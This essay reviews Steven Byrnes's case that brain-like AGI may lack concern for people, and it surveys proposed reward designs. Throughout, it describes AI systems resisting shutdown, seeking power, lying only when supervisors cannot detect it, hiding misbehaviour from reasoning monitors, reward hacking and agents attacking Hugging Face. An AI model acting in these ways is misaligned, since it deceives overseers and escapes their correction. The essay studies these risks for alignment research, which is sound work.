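Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require social instincts, so the makers of AGI may not have to include them. His main evidence is a few high-functioning sociopaths he has known well, who understood science, language and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, though their social feelings differ widely.

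Research on psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness, supports part of this. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined many studies in 2019 and found a correlation of only about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Maaike Cima and colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that the offenders knew right from wrong but didn't care. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt. They seemed able to imagine other people's feelings but less inclined to do so unprompted.

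The evidence on practical competence is less favourable to Byrnes. In a 2010 study of 203 managers and executives by Paul Babiak and colleagues, those with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for communication and strategic thinking, but worse ones for teamwork, management and overall performance. Impulsiveness may explain some of the worse ratings, and an AI needn't be impulsive. But psychopathy often combines impulsiveness with a lack of social feeling, so it is hard to learn from psychopaths what would happen if someone lacked only social feeling.

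Psychopaths grow up among other people, learn a language from them, and have some social drives. Byrnes says the sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than toys. The research shows that an intelligent adult can have very little concern for others, but not that a mind could become intelligent without any interest in people.

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic Reasoning About Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, argue that human-like intelligence can't develop without basic drives, including social ones. They therefore question the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If they are right, engineers who copied the brain would have to include social drives to get human-like intelligence. But the drive that a learner needs could be an interest in faces and voices, which Byrnes counts as possibly essential. Con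 artists have that interest too, so it wouldn't necessarily make an AI care about people.

Jilk and colleagues also deny that copying the brain would make AGI more dangerous than other designs. Nobody could check in advance everything any AGI might do in an unpredictable world, but researchers could at least compare a human-like AGI's behaviour with people's. This is an advantage if the AI's drives are also human-like. If engineers combined a human-like learning system with a drive to increase a bank balance, psychology would still help explain how the AI learned, but would be a much poorer guide to what it wanted.

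### Facts about people and concern for them

Byrnes argues that an AI wouldn't start to care about people just by learning about them. He gives the example of MuZero, which with a reward of 0 would act at random forever and never develop a goal of its own. This supports the claim that such a system gets its wants from reward. But a brain-like AGI would never have a reward of 0, because it would need something like curiosity in order to learn. MuZero also never meets anyone, so we can't infer from it what curiosity and years of human company would produce.

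In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an observer who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. She learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queuing gets it for him, and that nobody minds. These facts don't imply anything about what she ought to do. She'll join the queue if she already likes ice cream. Most people would react in other ways too, such as feeling sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts. Without them, the observer could know that Ahmed was sad without caring, just as a hunter can work out what a deer wants and use that knowledge to kill it.

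Byrnes takes no position on whether there are moral facts, but he argues that if someone keeps asking why she ought to do something, the answers must eventually reach something she finds appealing or unappealing in itself. An AI with no drive that could make kindness appealing in itself might still be kind to win allies. Some philosophers think instead that moral knowledge can motivate by itself, so a rational being that understood why cruelty was wrong would have a reason to avoid it and could act on that reason. The offenders in Cima's study are some evidence for Byrnes's view, since they could tell right from wrong without being moved by it.

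Experiments on mistaken goals raise a more difficult objection. Some agents in a maze came to pursue keys for their own sake because keys had helped them open chests. An AI that nearly always gained by treating people well might likewise come to value that for its own sake. Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent will always cooperate if it gains from cooperating in 95 per cent of situations. A brain-like AI would keep learning, so the first time it profited from betraying someone, the reward would start to correct its values. But the AI would have to try betrayal first, and Byrnes accepts that an agent can avoid an experience because of what it already wants, as he does with cigarettes. A learned dislike of betrayal could therefore last if it became strong before the AI met much temptation.

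### From indifference to danger

Indifference to people is harmless in a chess program, and Byrnes doesn't mind chess programs being ruthless. A more general AI with the same indifference could be dangerous because of its instrumental goals. Almost any long project goes better if the AI keeps running and has more money, computers and influence, so it has a reason to pursue these things even if none of them is an innate drive.

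Whether an AI gains by acquiring resources depends partly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 a day, but could spend ten days earning nothing while it acquires more computers, and then earn 3 a day indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ per day, the return is 1/(1 − γ) if it carries on as before and 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) if it gets the computers. Getting them is better only if 3γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.9. If γ is 0.99, getting the computers is worth about 2.7 times as much as carrying on, but if γ is 0.8, it is worth less.

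Whether an AI would resist being switched off depends partly on what it wants. Byrnes calls a preference "consequentialist" if it is about the state of the world after the AI acts, especially long after. Suppose an AI wants a better solar cell to exist in ten years, and thinks the chance is 80 per cent if it keeps running and 30 per cent if its owners switch it off tonight. It has a strong reason to stop them from switching it off. An AI that wanted to work on solar cells only for as long as its owners wished would not have that reason.

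A small change in a goal can have a similar effect. Byrnes points out that an AI that wants a particular person to end up in charge might lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible, and hand it over to him years later. If the AI instead wants him to remain in charge throughout, that plan fails as soon as it locks him up.

Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to achieve something ambitious is to want it achieved. He thinks it could have other preferences too, just as people care about results but also want to be good friends while they pursue them. The first superintelligence could probably prevent rivals from appearing even if its motives were as mixed as a person's, which is his reply to people who expect competition to eliminate such AIs. He also thinks others are probably wrong to expect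 an AI's concern for results to overwhelm its other preferences as it reflects on them, since it could put all its intelligence into being loyal instead of treating loyalty as a rule to get around.

He takes more seriously the argument that training favours AIs that care only about results, because they will often earn more reward than AIs with scruples. He considers this a real danger with the kinds of reward function programmers normally use.

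A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* added that scruples might not survive when an AI builds another AI. An AI that merely dislikes committing murder itself might build a successor without that dislike, whereas one that wants more people to live would want its successor to share this aim. Byrnes answered that someone who built a robot to murder a friend would still be a bad friend, so a sense of responsibility might carry over. But he wasn't sure this would close every loophole.

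### Rewarding the means as well as the end

An AI could also come to treat a means as an end because its reward function includes rewards for intermediate steps, which programmers often add to speed up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a very simple example to show how badly this can go.

An AI that bids for contracts illustrates their example. Most days it waits, for a true reward of 0. Each day it waits, there is a 1 per cent chance that a customer invites a bid. The AI then spends one day preparing the bid, which costs 1, wins a contract worth 100 the next day, and goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and brings in a net 99, or about 0.97 a day.

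Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for a day of preparation, because preparation leads to contracts. If the AI submits its bids, it gets 105 per cycle, or about 1.03 a day. If it keeps preparing the same bid forever, it gets 5 a day. So it will never submit the bid, and its owners will lose 1 every day, the worst possible result in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly treating means as ends has this effect if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

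An AI can make this mistake when it learns its reward function from people's choices. The usual method assumes that people choose whatever is most rewarding at the time, but people also think about what will come next. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for her health, and the AI may conclude that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, the method learns the value of each situation and treats it as the reward.

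Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

The same mistake could make an AI resist shutdown. If people want an AI to shut down and its learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the AI might stay on to keep collecting those rewards. Marklund and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Their proofs apply to the three-situation example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing means with ends to be too strict for real systems.

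In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a partial remedy, a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. In the contract example, the AI could get 5 when it started to prepare, nothing for continuing, and −5 when it moved on, so it would gain nothing by delaying. But the designer has to build the reward in this form, and a reward learned from people's choices may not have it.

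### A cortex without the old drives

As Byrnes summarises Hawkins's view, an artificial cortex would be as harmless as a map on a table, because the urge to survive comes from older parts of the brain that Hawkins isn't trying to copy. Byrnes says this summary may be a little unfair.

Hawkins is right that an AI needn't inherit a fear of death. But as the solar cell example shows, an AI that has a long-term aim and can make plans can try to stay in operation without that fear. A system that only answered questions about its model might avoid the problem, though it would still need something to direct its attention while it learned. It also wouldn't start companies or run research projects by itself. Byrnes expects people to want AGI that does, so they would add a reward system.

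Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book, *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins says in one chapter that the model in the cortex has no values. But in another he says that "we" are that model, trapped in a body largely controlled by the old brain and hoping for a better future, which the model couldn't do without values.

### People as evidence for optimism

Optimists can point out that reward helped train billions of people, most of whom care about someone. Byrnes agrees this shows that a mind trained partly by reward can care about others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably could too. But he thinks that people care because evolution gave them social instincts, and that programmers won't build these into an AI by default.

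Byrnes's reply depends on his account of where concern for others comes from. If Millidge is right that empathy arises from ordinary learning, human kindness is better evidence about AI than Byrnes thinks. Even then, an AI whose rewards had nothing to do with hunger, pain or company might find little in a person's situation that resembled its own.

### Imitation and reward

LLMs are the other main evidence for optimism. Byrnes accepts that they generally seem nice, but thinks this comes from the unusual way they learn. When an LLM learns to predict the next word a person would write, it also learns to write that word. People, by contrast, predict a friend's words as sounds, and have to send commands to their mouths to say those words themselves. They imitate others only when they want to. For example, they are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up than if someone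 they despise does.

Byrnes therefore thinks a brain-like AGI would learn how kind people behave without being inclined to behave that way. He estimates that 99 per cent of the explanation for an LLM's skilful behaviour is that people would do something similar. In his partly invented example, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Learning from text raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, a factor of 10⁴⁷, and later training with feedback and rewards raises it to 30 per cent, a factor of 300.

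By that measure, imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement, which is close to his estimate. But we can't infer much about motives from it. An LLM learns from text to imitate both good people and dishonest ones, and a small amount of further training could determine which it usually resembles. This effect can be strong. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. In some experiments, telling a model that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the misbehaviour elsewhere.

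Byrnes predicted in 2025 that LLMs would become more ruthless as developers relied more on rewarding correct answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this prediction. But in the introduction to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the interviewer is surprised by how capable Anthropic's Claude Code had become while remaining friendly. Neither case shows how much of the behaviour came from reward.

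Byrnes thinks that even if LLMs could reach superintelligence, they would lose the good conduct they had learned by imitation along the way. He argues that an AI inventing whole new sciences would have to use results to decide which of its new ideas to keep, and that over time, what it learned from results would far outweigh what it had learned from people. He doesn't think it could avoid this by imitating how people make discoveries. He says an LLM can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to invent a new field.

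Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the change from current AI would be so sharp. He expects developers who returned to systems like MuZero would probably use LLMs as components, and that many current safety methods would still work. An AI built this way would start with a character learned from people instead of none.

A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought an AI's character could last as it learned. Developers could keep training that character, and the AI could check whether each new lesson fit its values, much as people notice when a project starts to conflict with what they care about. The reader put the chance of a good outcome for AGI above 50 per cent, but was less confident about superintelligence. For the character to last, developers would have to keep training it even when this made the AI less effective, and the AI would have to judge its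 own values honestly even when a dishonest judgement would earn more reward.

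## Reward designs meant to make an AI care about people

Byrnes expects the first makers of brain-like AGI to leave out concern for people, because nobody knows how to write it as a reward function. Researchers have suggested several reward designs, but most are still sketches, and the few experiments have used very small simulated agents.

### Rewards from measurements of the world

When developers adjust an LLM with human feedback, a person usually reads an answer and judges whether it is good. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that this person judges the answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert can say that a cake recipe looks right, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. They also argue that an AI trained this way can't find better strategies if its judges don't recognise them as better. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from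 consequences such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, a user's resting heart rate, or her report of how bad her headache is.

An AI that maximised just one of these measurements would be hard to direct towards what a particular user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network could compute the reward. It would receive a record of the AI's interactions with the user and the world, and select which measurements count towards the reward. If a user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

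Her feedback would then adjust the network. Suppose the network starts by giving steps a weight of 0.8 and sleep 0.2, and the AI gets her out walking at five every morning. If she complains of exhaustion, her feedback could change both weights to 0.5, and the AI would learn to let her sleep. Most of the AI's learning would come from measurements, which are plentiful, so the user would need to give feedback only occasionally.

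Silver and Sutton offer this as one possible approach and report no experiments with it. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes accepts that feedback can correct obvious faults. If a system can learn that getting a maths problem right is good, he says, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad.

But feedback corrects only the faults that somebody notices. Another of Silver and Sutton's examples is an AI that helps a user learn Spanish and gets its reward from her exam results. It could improve those results by teaching her Spanish or by changing her marks in the school's computer. If it changes her marks and she doesn't find out, she'll say she is satisfied, and her feedback won't lead the network to change the reward. A more capable AI could also manipulate her feedback by flattering or frightening her. Feedback also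 comes too late if the AI does something irreversible, which Byrnes names as an exception to the rule that an AI can keep learning from its mistakes.

A reader asked Byrnes why a captured revolutionary might let himself be tortured to death when he could end the pain by revealing a secret. Byrnes answered that the brain's reward function responds to feeling liked and admired as well as to pain, and that the prisoner stays silent if the drive to feel liked and admired is stronger. A reward made from heart rates and exam results would not give an AI that drive.

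### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Grounded rewards depend on what an AI does and what happens next. Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist" and argued in 2025 that they tend to teach an AI to avoid getting caught.

Suppose an AI has 100 opportunities to gain 1 point by lying. Its supervisors can detect 20 of the lies, and they take away 10 points for each one they detect.

| What the AI does | Points gained | Points lost | Total |
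|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lies | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Lies only when its supervisors can't detect it | 80 | 0 | 80 |

An AI that can't tell which lies its supervisors will detect earns the most by being honest, because it loses an average of 1 point per lie. An AI that can tell earns the most by lying 80 times. Even if the supervisors become able to detect 95 of the lies, selective lying still earns 5 points more than honesty. So this kind of training may work well on a weak AI and stop working as the AI gets better at predicting its supervisors.

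In Byrnes's account of social instincts, people also get rewards that depend on their thoughts. Someone can feel proud of telling the truth even if nobody else will ever know. If programmers could give an AI a negative reward whenever it thought about deceiving someone, that reward would discourage the plan before the AI acted on it.

To do this, they would have to recognise the thought, but the AI's concepts would be unlabelled patterns of activity. In *Conclusion* (2026), the last post of his series, Byrnes suggests starting with a long list of concepts and many labelled examples, then looking for patterns of activity that accompany each concept. The list could come from Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge, which has hundreds of thousands of concepts. But he expects an AGI's world model to grow to terabytes and include ideas that people would need years to understand, if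 they could at all. A detector for deception would have to keep working as the AI's ideas changed.

A penalty for bad thoughts can also fail in the same way as a penalty for bad behaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised models whose written reasoning showed misbehaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that models under strong enough pressure learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Activity inside a network is much harder to check than written reasoning.

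Byrnes also describes a dilemma about when to stop training. If a detector's outputs keep training the AI, it will also learn the detector's mistakes. If programmers stop training, the AI will have to judge new technologies and ideas by reactions it learned before they existed. He finds both options hard to accept, but notes that human societies face the same problem as their values change.

### An AI that wants what its supervisors want

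Byrnes has two broad plans for brain-like AGI. In the first, "controlled AGI", programmers would give the AI particular aims by the same process that made him want Swedish cake. They would use labelled examples to teach it a concept, such as being helpful, then send a reward whenever that concept was active.

The plan has trouble with unusual cases. Byrnes gives the example of talking a religious fundamentalist out of his belief in a false god. It isn't clear whether this would be helpful, because it fits some of the things people associate with helpfulness and conflicts with others. An AI that invented new technologies would meet many more cases like this, and Byrnes says he has no great ideas for getting it to resolve them in ways people would endorse.

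He also doesn't think it would be safe to make the AI want its supervisors' approval. If it wanted immediate approval of each answer, he would expect it to flatter them. If it wanted their approval in the long run, it would have a reason to take control and make them change their minds. He is now much more pessimistic about this plan than about his second one.

### An AI with selected social instincts

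In the second plan, programmers would give the AI some of the social rewards that Byrnes thinks make people kind. He would include sympathy, which makes other people's happiness rewarding, and the reward for approval.

Human social instincts also produce spite, but Byrnes thinks programmers could leave it out of an AI by keeping f, the friend-or-enemy term in his circuit, above 0. However, the circuit models other people's feelings using one's own, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread people who did. He thinks the AI might need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

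Sympathy can be dangerous too. An AI with no other social drive might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip because it would make them feel good. Byrnes hopes that approval would prevent this by making the AI proud of following social norms and respecting what people want for themselves. He reasons that extremely weak sympathy would do nothing and extremely strong sympathy would override everything else, so there should be a range in between where it is useful and safe. That range may not exist, since a moderate amount might be both too weak to help much and strong enough to do harm. Even if it does exist, nobody knows how to find the right strength.

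The reward for approval could make an AI seek status. A superintelligence that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Byrnes also worries that an AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. People can approve of an AI for many reasons, but in every case it has made a good impression on them, so the reward most reliably trains it to make good impressions.

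Byrnes's tentative solution is to make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. He compares such an AI to a man who loves wine, comes to admire people who know a lot about it, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. An AI that loved understanding might come to take pride in being truthful. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed this way, but admits that the mechanism looks convoluted and that he is unsure of some details.

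Human sympathy is selective. People reliably care about their families and hardly ever about bacteria, and their concern for everything in between varies a lot. An AI could err by ignoring some people or by spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could use existing software that detects human speech and faces in place of the brain's innate detectors, and tune it to respond to everyone. But an AI that learned from the same kind of reward as people would share their incentive to look away from suffering.

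The most serious objection is that these instincts evolved among people of roughly equal power, who could catch and shame one another. Byrnes argues both sides of this. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be able to lie with no realistic chance of being caught, and then the thought of shame would no longer deter it.

On the other hand, Byrnes says he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but doesn't mind annoying people when he is sure he's right. This suggests he cares more about being an honest person than about avoiding disapproval. People can also be moved by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, although a cartoon character can't punish anyone. Byrnes also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. But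 Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and more powerful countries, so his example is weak evidence about a mind that no one could restrain. Byrnes concludes that some motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if programmers set up the rewards correctly.

Nobody has built an AI with these rewards, and the brain theory they are based on is largely untested. Byrnes most favours an AI that wants to work out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and discuss it with people. He expects even this to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

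### A research field for reward functions

In 2025 Byrnes called for a new research field of reward function design, and he repeats the call in *Conclusion*. He complains that RL researchers have put far more effort into how to maximise a reward than into what the reward should be. He wants dozens more ideas to add to existing ones such as curiosity rewards, progress rewards of the kind Ng studied, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour.

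He sees the same gap in neuroscience. To study how rats learn, an experimenter needs only one thing they like, such as cheese, and one thing they dislike, such as an electric shock. The rest of the rats' reward function doesn't matter to the experiment. His impression is that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none directly on what its reward function is.

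Research on these reward designs gets little money. Byrnes cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide, and thinks technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs probably gets well under 1 per cent of it. That would be well under $1.5 million a year, and reward design is only part of that research.

### Guardrails that an AI can't change

LeCun proposes putting an AI's basic drives in a module that the AI can't alter. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the agent minimises a cost, which is like a reward with the sign reversed. Programmers write one part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, and learning never changes it. The other part comes from a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The agent uses its world model to find the plan with the lowest total cost.

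LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost could include social drives, such as seeking human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that he had been recommending a version of this for years. He wanted AIs that could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, subject to built-in guardrails. Two important guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, and simpler ones included not running people over.

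One advantage of LeCun's guardrails is that they would apply to every plan as the AI considered it, and a prompt couldn't delete them from the intrinsic cost. An LLM's good conduct depends mostly on its training, and users can sometimes get around it with a clever prompt.

However, if a guardrail is just one cost among several, a big enough benefit can outweigh it. Brennan and colleagues analyse this problem with the example of an assistant that must decide whether to share a document. Suppose that it weighs the urgency of the request, U, against the sensitivity of the document, S, and shares the document with probability

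P = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.18U − 2.98S))

These weights worked best in the researchers' simulated environment. If S is 2.5, people there never approve of sharing. The assistant shares the document about 0.5 per cent of the time when U is 1, but 99.6 per cent of the time when U is 6.

A strict ban would avoid this, and LeCun's phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests he has one in mind. But the guardrail would still have to detect what it forbids. A fixed program can detect a pedestrian in front of a car, but to tell whether a business plan will leave people miserable in five years, it would have to interpret concepts in the AI's learned world model, so the symbol grounding problem returns. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper doesn't solve the problem of writing such drives so that they have the intended effect.

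Meta used V-JEPA 2 robots to test another part of LeCun's plan, choosing actions with a learned world model. The robots chose the actions whose predicted outcome was closest to a picture of the goal. That objective did not involve people, so the results are not evidence about guardrails or empathy.

### Learning rules from people

If an AI could learn how to behave from the people around it, programmers wouldn't have to write every rule. Brennan and colleagues study when this would work and how long it would last. In their model, many copies of an AI face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. People then reward one of the two actions. Each copy that took that action produces m new copies, and the rest disappear.

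Suppose people reward the task 80 per cent of the time and the rule 20 per cent of the time. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8. A single copy would earn a reward more often by always choosing the task, 80 per cent of the time instead of 68. But if every copy did that, the whole population would disappear the first time people rewarded the rule. The result depends on people rewarding the same choice in every copy each time. If each copy served a different customer who judged it separately, always choosing the task would produce the fastest growth.

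An AI can learn how often to break a rule for the sake of a task by counting how often people reward the task. In the simplest version, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where n is the number of times it has faced the situation and k is the number of times people rewarded the task. If people rewarded only the rule all 100 times, the probability is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. The researchers call this process socialisation.

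They then imagine moving the AI to a test environment that rewards only the task. It takes 100 occasions there before the AI breaks the rule half the time, so a long upbringing gives it a lot of resistance. But the first violation will probably come within 12 occasions. If 100 copies are running, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one breaks the rule on the first occasion.

An AI that gradually forgets has much less protection. Suppose each new experience moves its probability of breaking the rule 10 per cent of the way towards whatever the environment has just rewarded. After seven occasions in the test environment, it will break the rule at least half the time, however long its upbringing. The dopamine learning rule with a fixed learning rate forgets in the same way. This supports Byrnes's comparison with a grown child who moves to a distant city, at least for AIs that learn like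 this. Such an AI would have to keep being rewarded for good conduct for that conduct to last.

The researchers also compare learning with a permanent ban. If people never approve of breaking the rule, an AI that starts with no leaning either way breaks it an average of 4.5 times over 139 occasions, while an AI with a ban never breaks it. But if people reward the task 5 per cent of the time, the AI with the ban can't find this out, and all its copies disappear after an average of 20 occasions. A ban therefore makes most sense when designers are sure of the rule and a single violation would be disastrous.

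Brennan and colleagues tested some of these ideas on small neural networks in 144 invented situations. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by trial and error to repeat rewarded actions. A predicting network that could practise on its whole history very closely matched how often people rewarded each action. The reward-trained networks moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often.

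The two kinds of network also differed when the researchers made the task far more valuable than it had ever been in training, in situations where people never approved of breaking the rule. The predicting networks broke the rule 8 or 9 per cent of the time. The reward-trained networks, which had followed it every time within the range they were trained on, broke it 69 to 83 per cent of the time. Giving a predicting network an extra input that marked the situations with a strict rule raised its rate from 8 to 43 per cent.

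These results are averages over five runs of very simple networks, and the researchers say they don't show how deployed language models work. Still, a brain-like AI would learn what to want from reward, so the failure of the reward-trained networks is the more worrying result. The model also describes conduct and includes nothing like concern for anyone. An AI learns whatever its environment rewards, so people would socialise it to be cruel if they rewarded cruelty, or to fool them if they were easy to fool.

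### Drives that come from survival

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) wants an AI to acquire its drives without a reward for any particular behaviour. He would divide the AI into an "id", which decides whether to continue, stop or change what the AI is doing, and an "ego", such as an LLM, which works out how to do it. Shkolnikov takes the names from Freud but uses them only to label the two jobs.

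He has tested only a tiny id, in a simulated Petri dish. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers steers a body that resembles a bacterium. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When its time runs out, a mutated copy of a controller that still has time left replaces it. The controllers have no instruction to look for food, but those that stay near it last longer and leave more copies.

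In the first version, a rough guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. The controllers evolved a constant backward push that stopped the body from turning and left it just inside the feeding area, rather than learning to steer with their senses as Shkolnikov had expected. He then made the guidance out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well. The controllers now learned to use their sense of where the food was, and spent 68 to 86 per cent of their time near it, compared with about 40 per cent for the best constant push.

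Finally, he swapped left and right in the food sensor. Controllers that had stopped evolving steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Those that kept evolving learned the new arrangement and did better than the best constant push in all three runs.

The last experiment shows why an AI might need to keep adapting after its release, but Shkolnikov acknowledges that adaptation could also gradually remove a rule for good conduct if breaking it helped the AI persist. He would keep permissions and strict limits outside the part that adapts. He hasn't tested those limits, or an id connected to an LLM.

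Selecting for survival also seems a poor way to make an AI care about people. It favours whatever keeps an AI running, which could include resisting anyone who tried to switch it off. The Petri dish contained food and a body but no one to care about, so the experiment can't show whether concern for others would develop.
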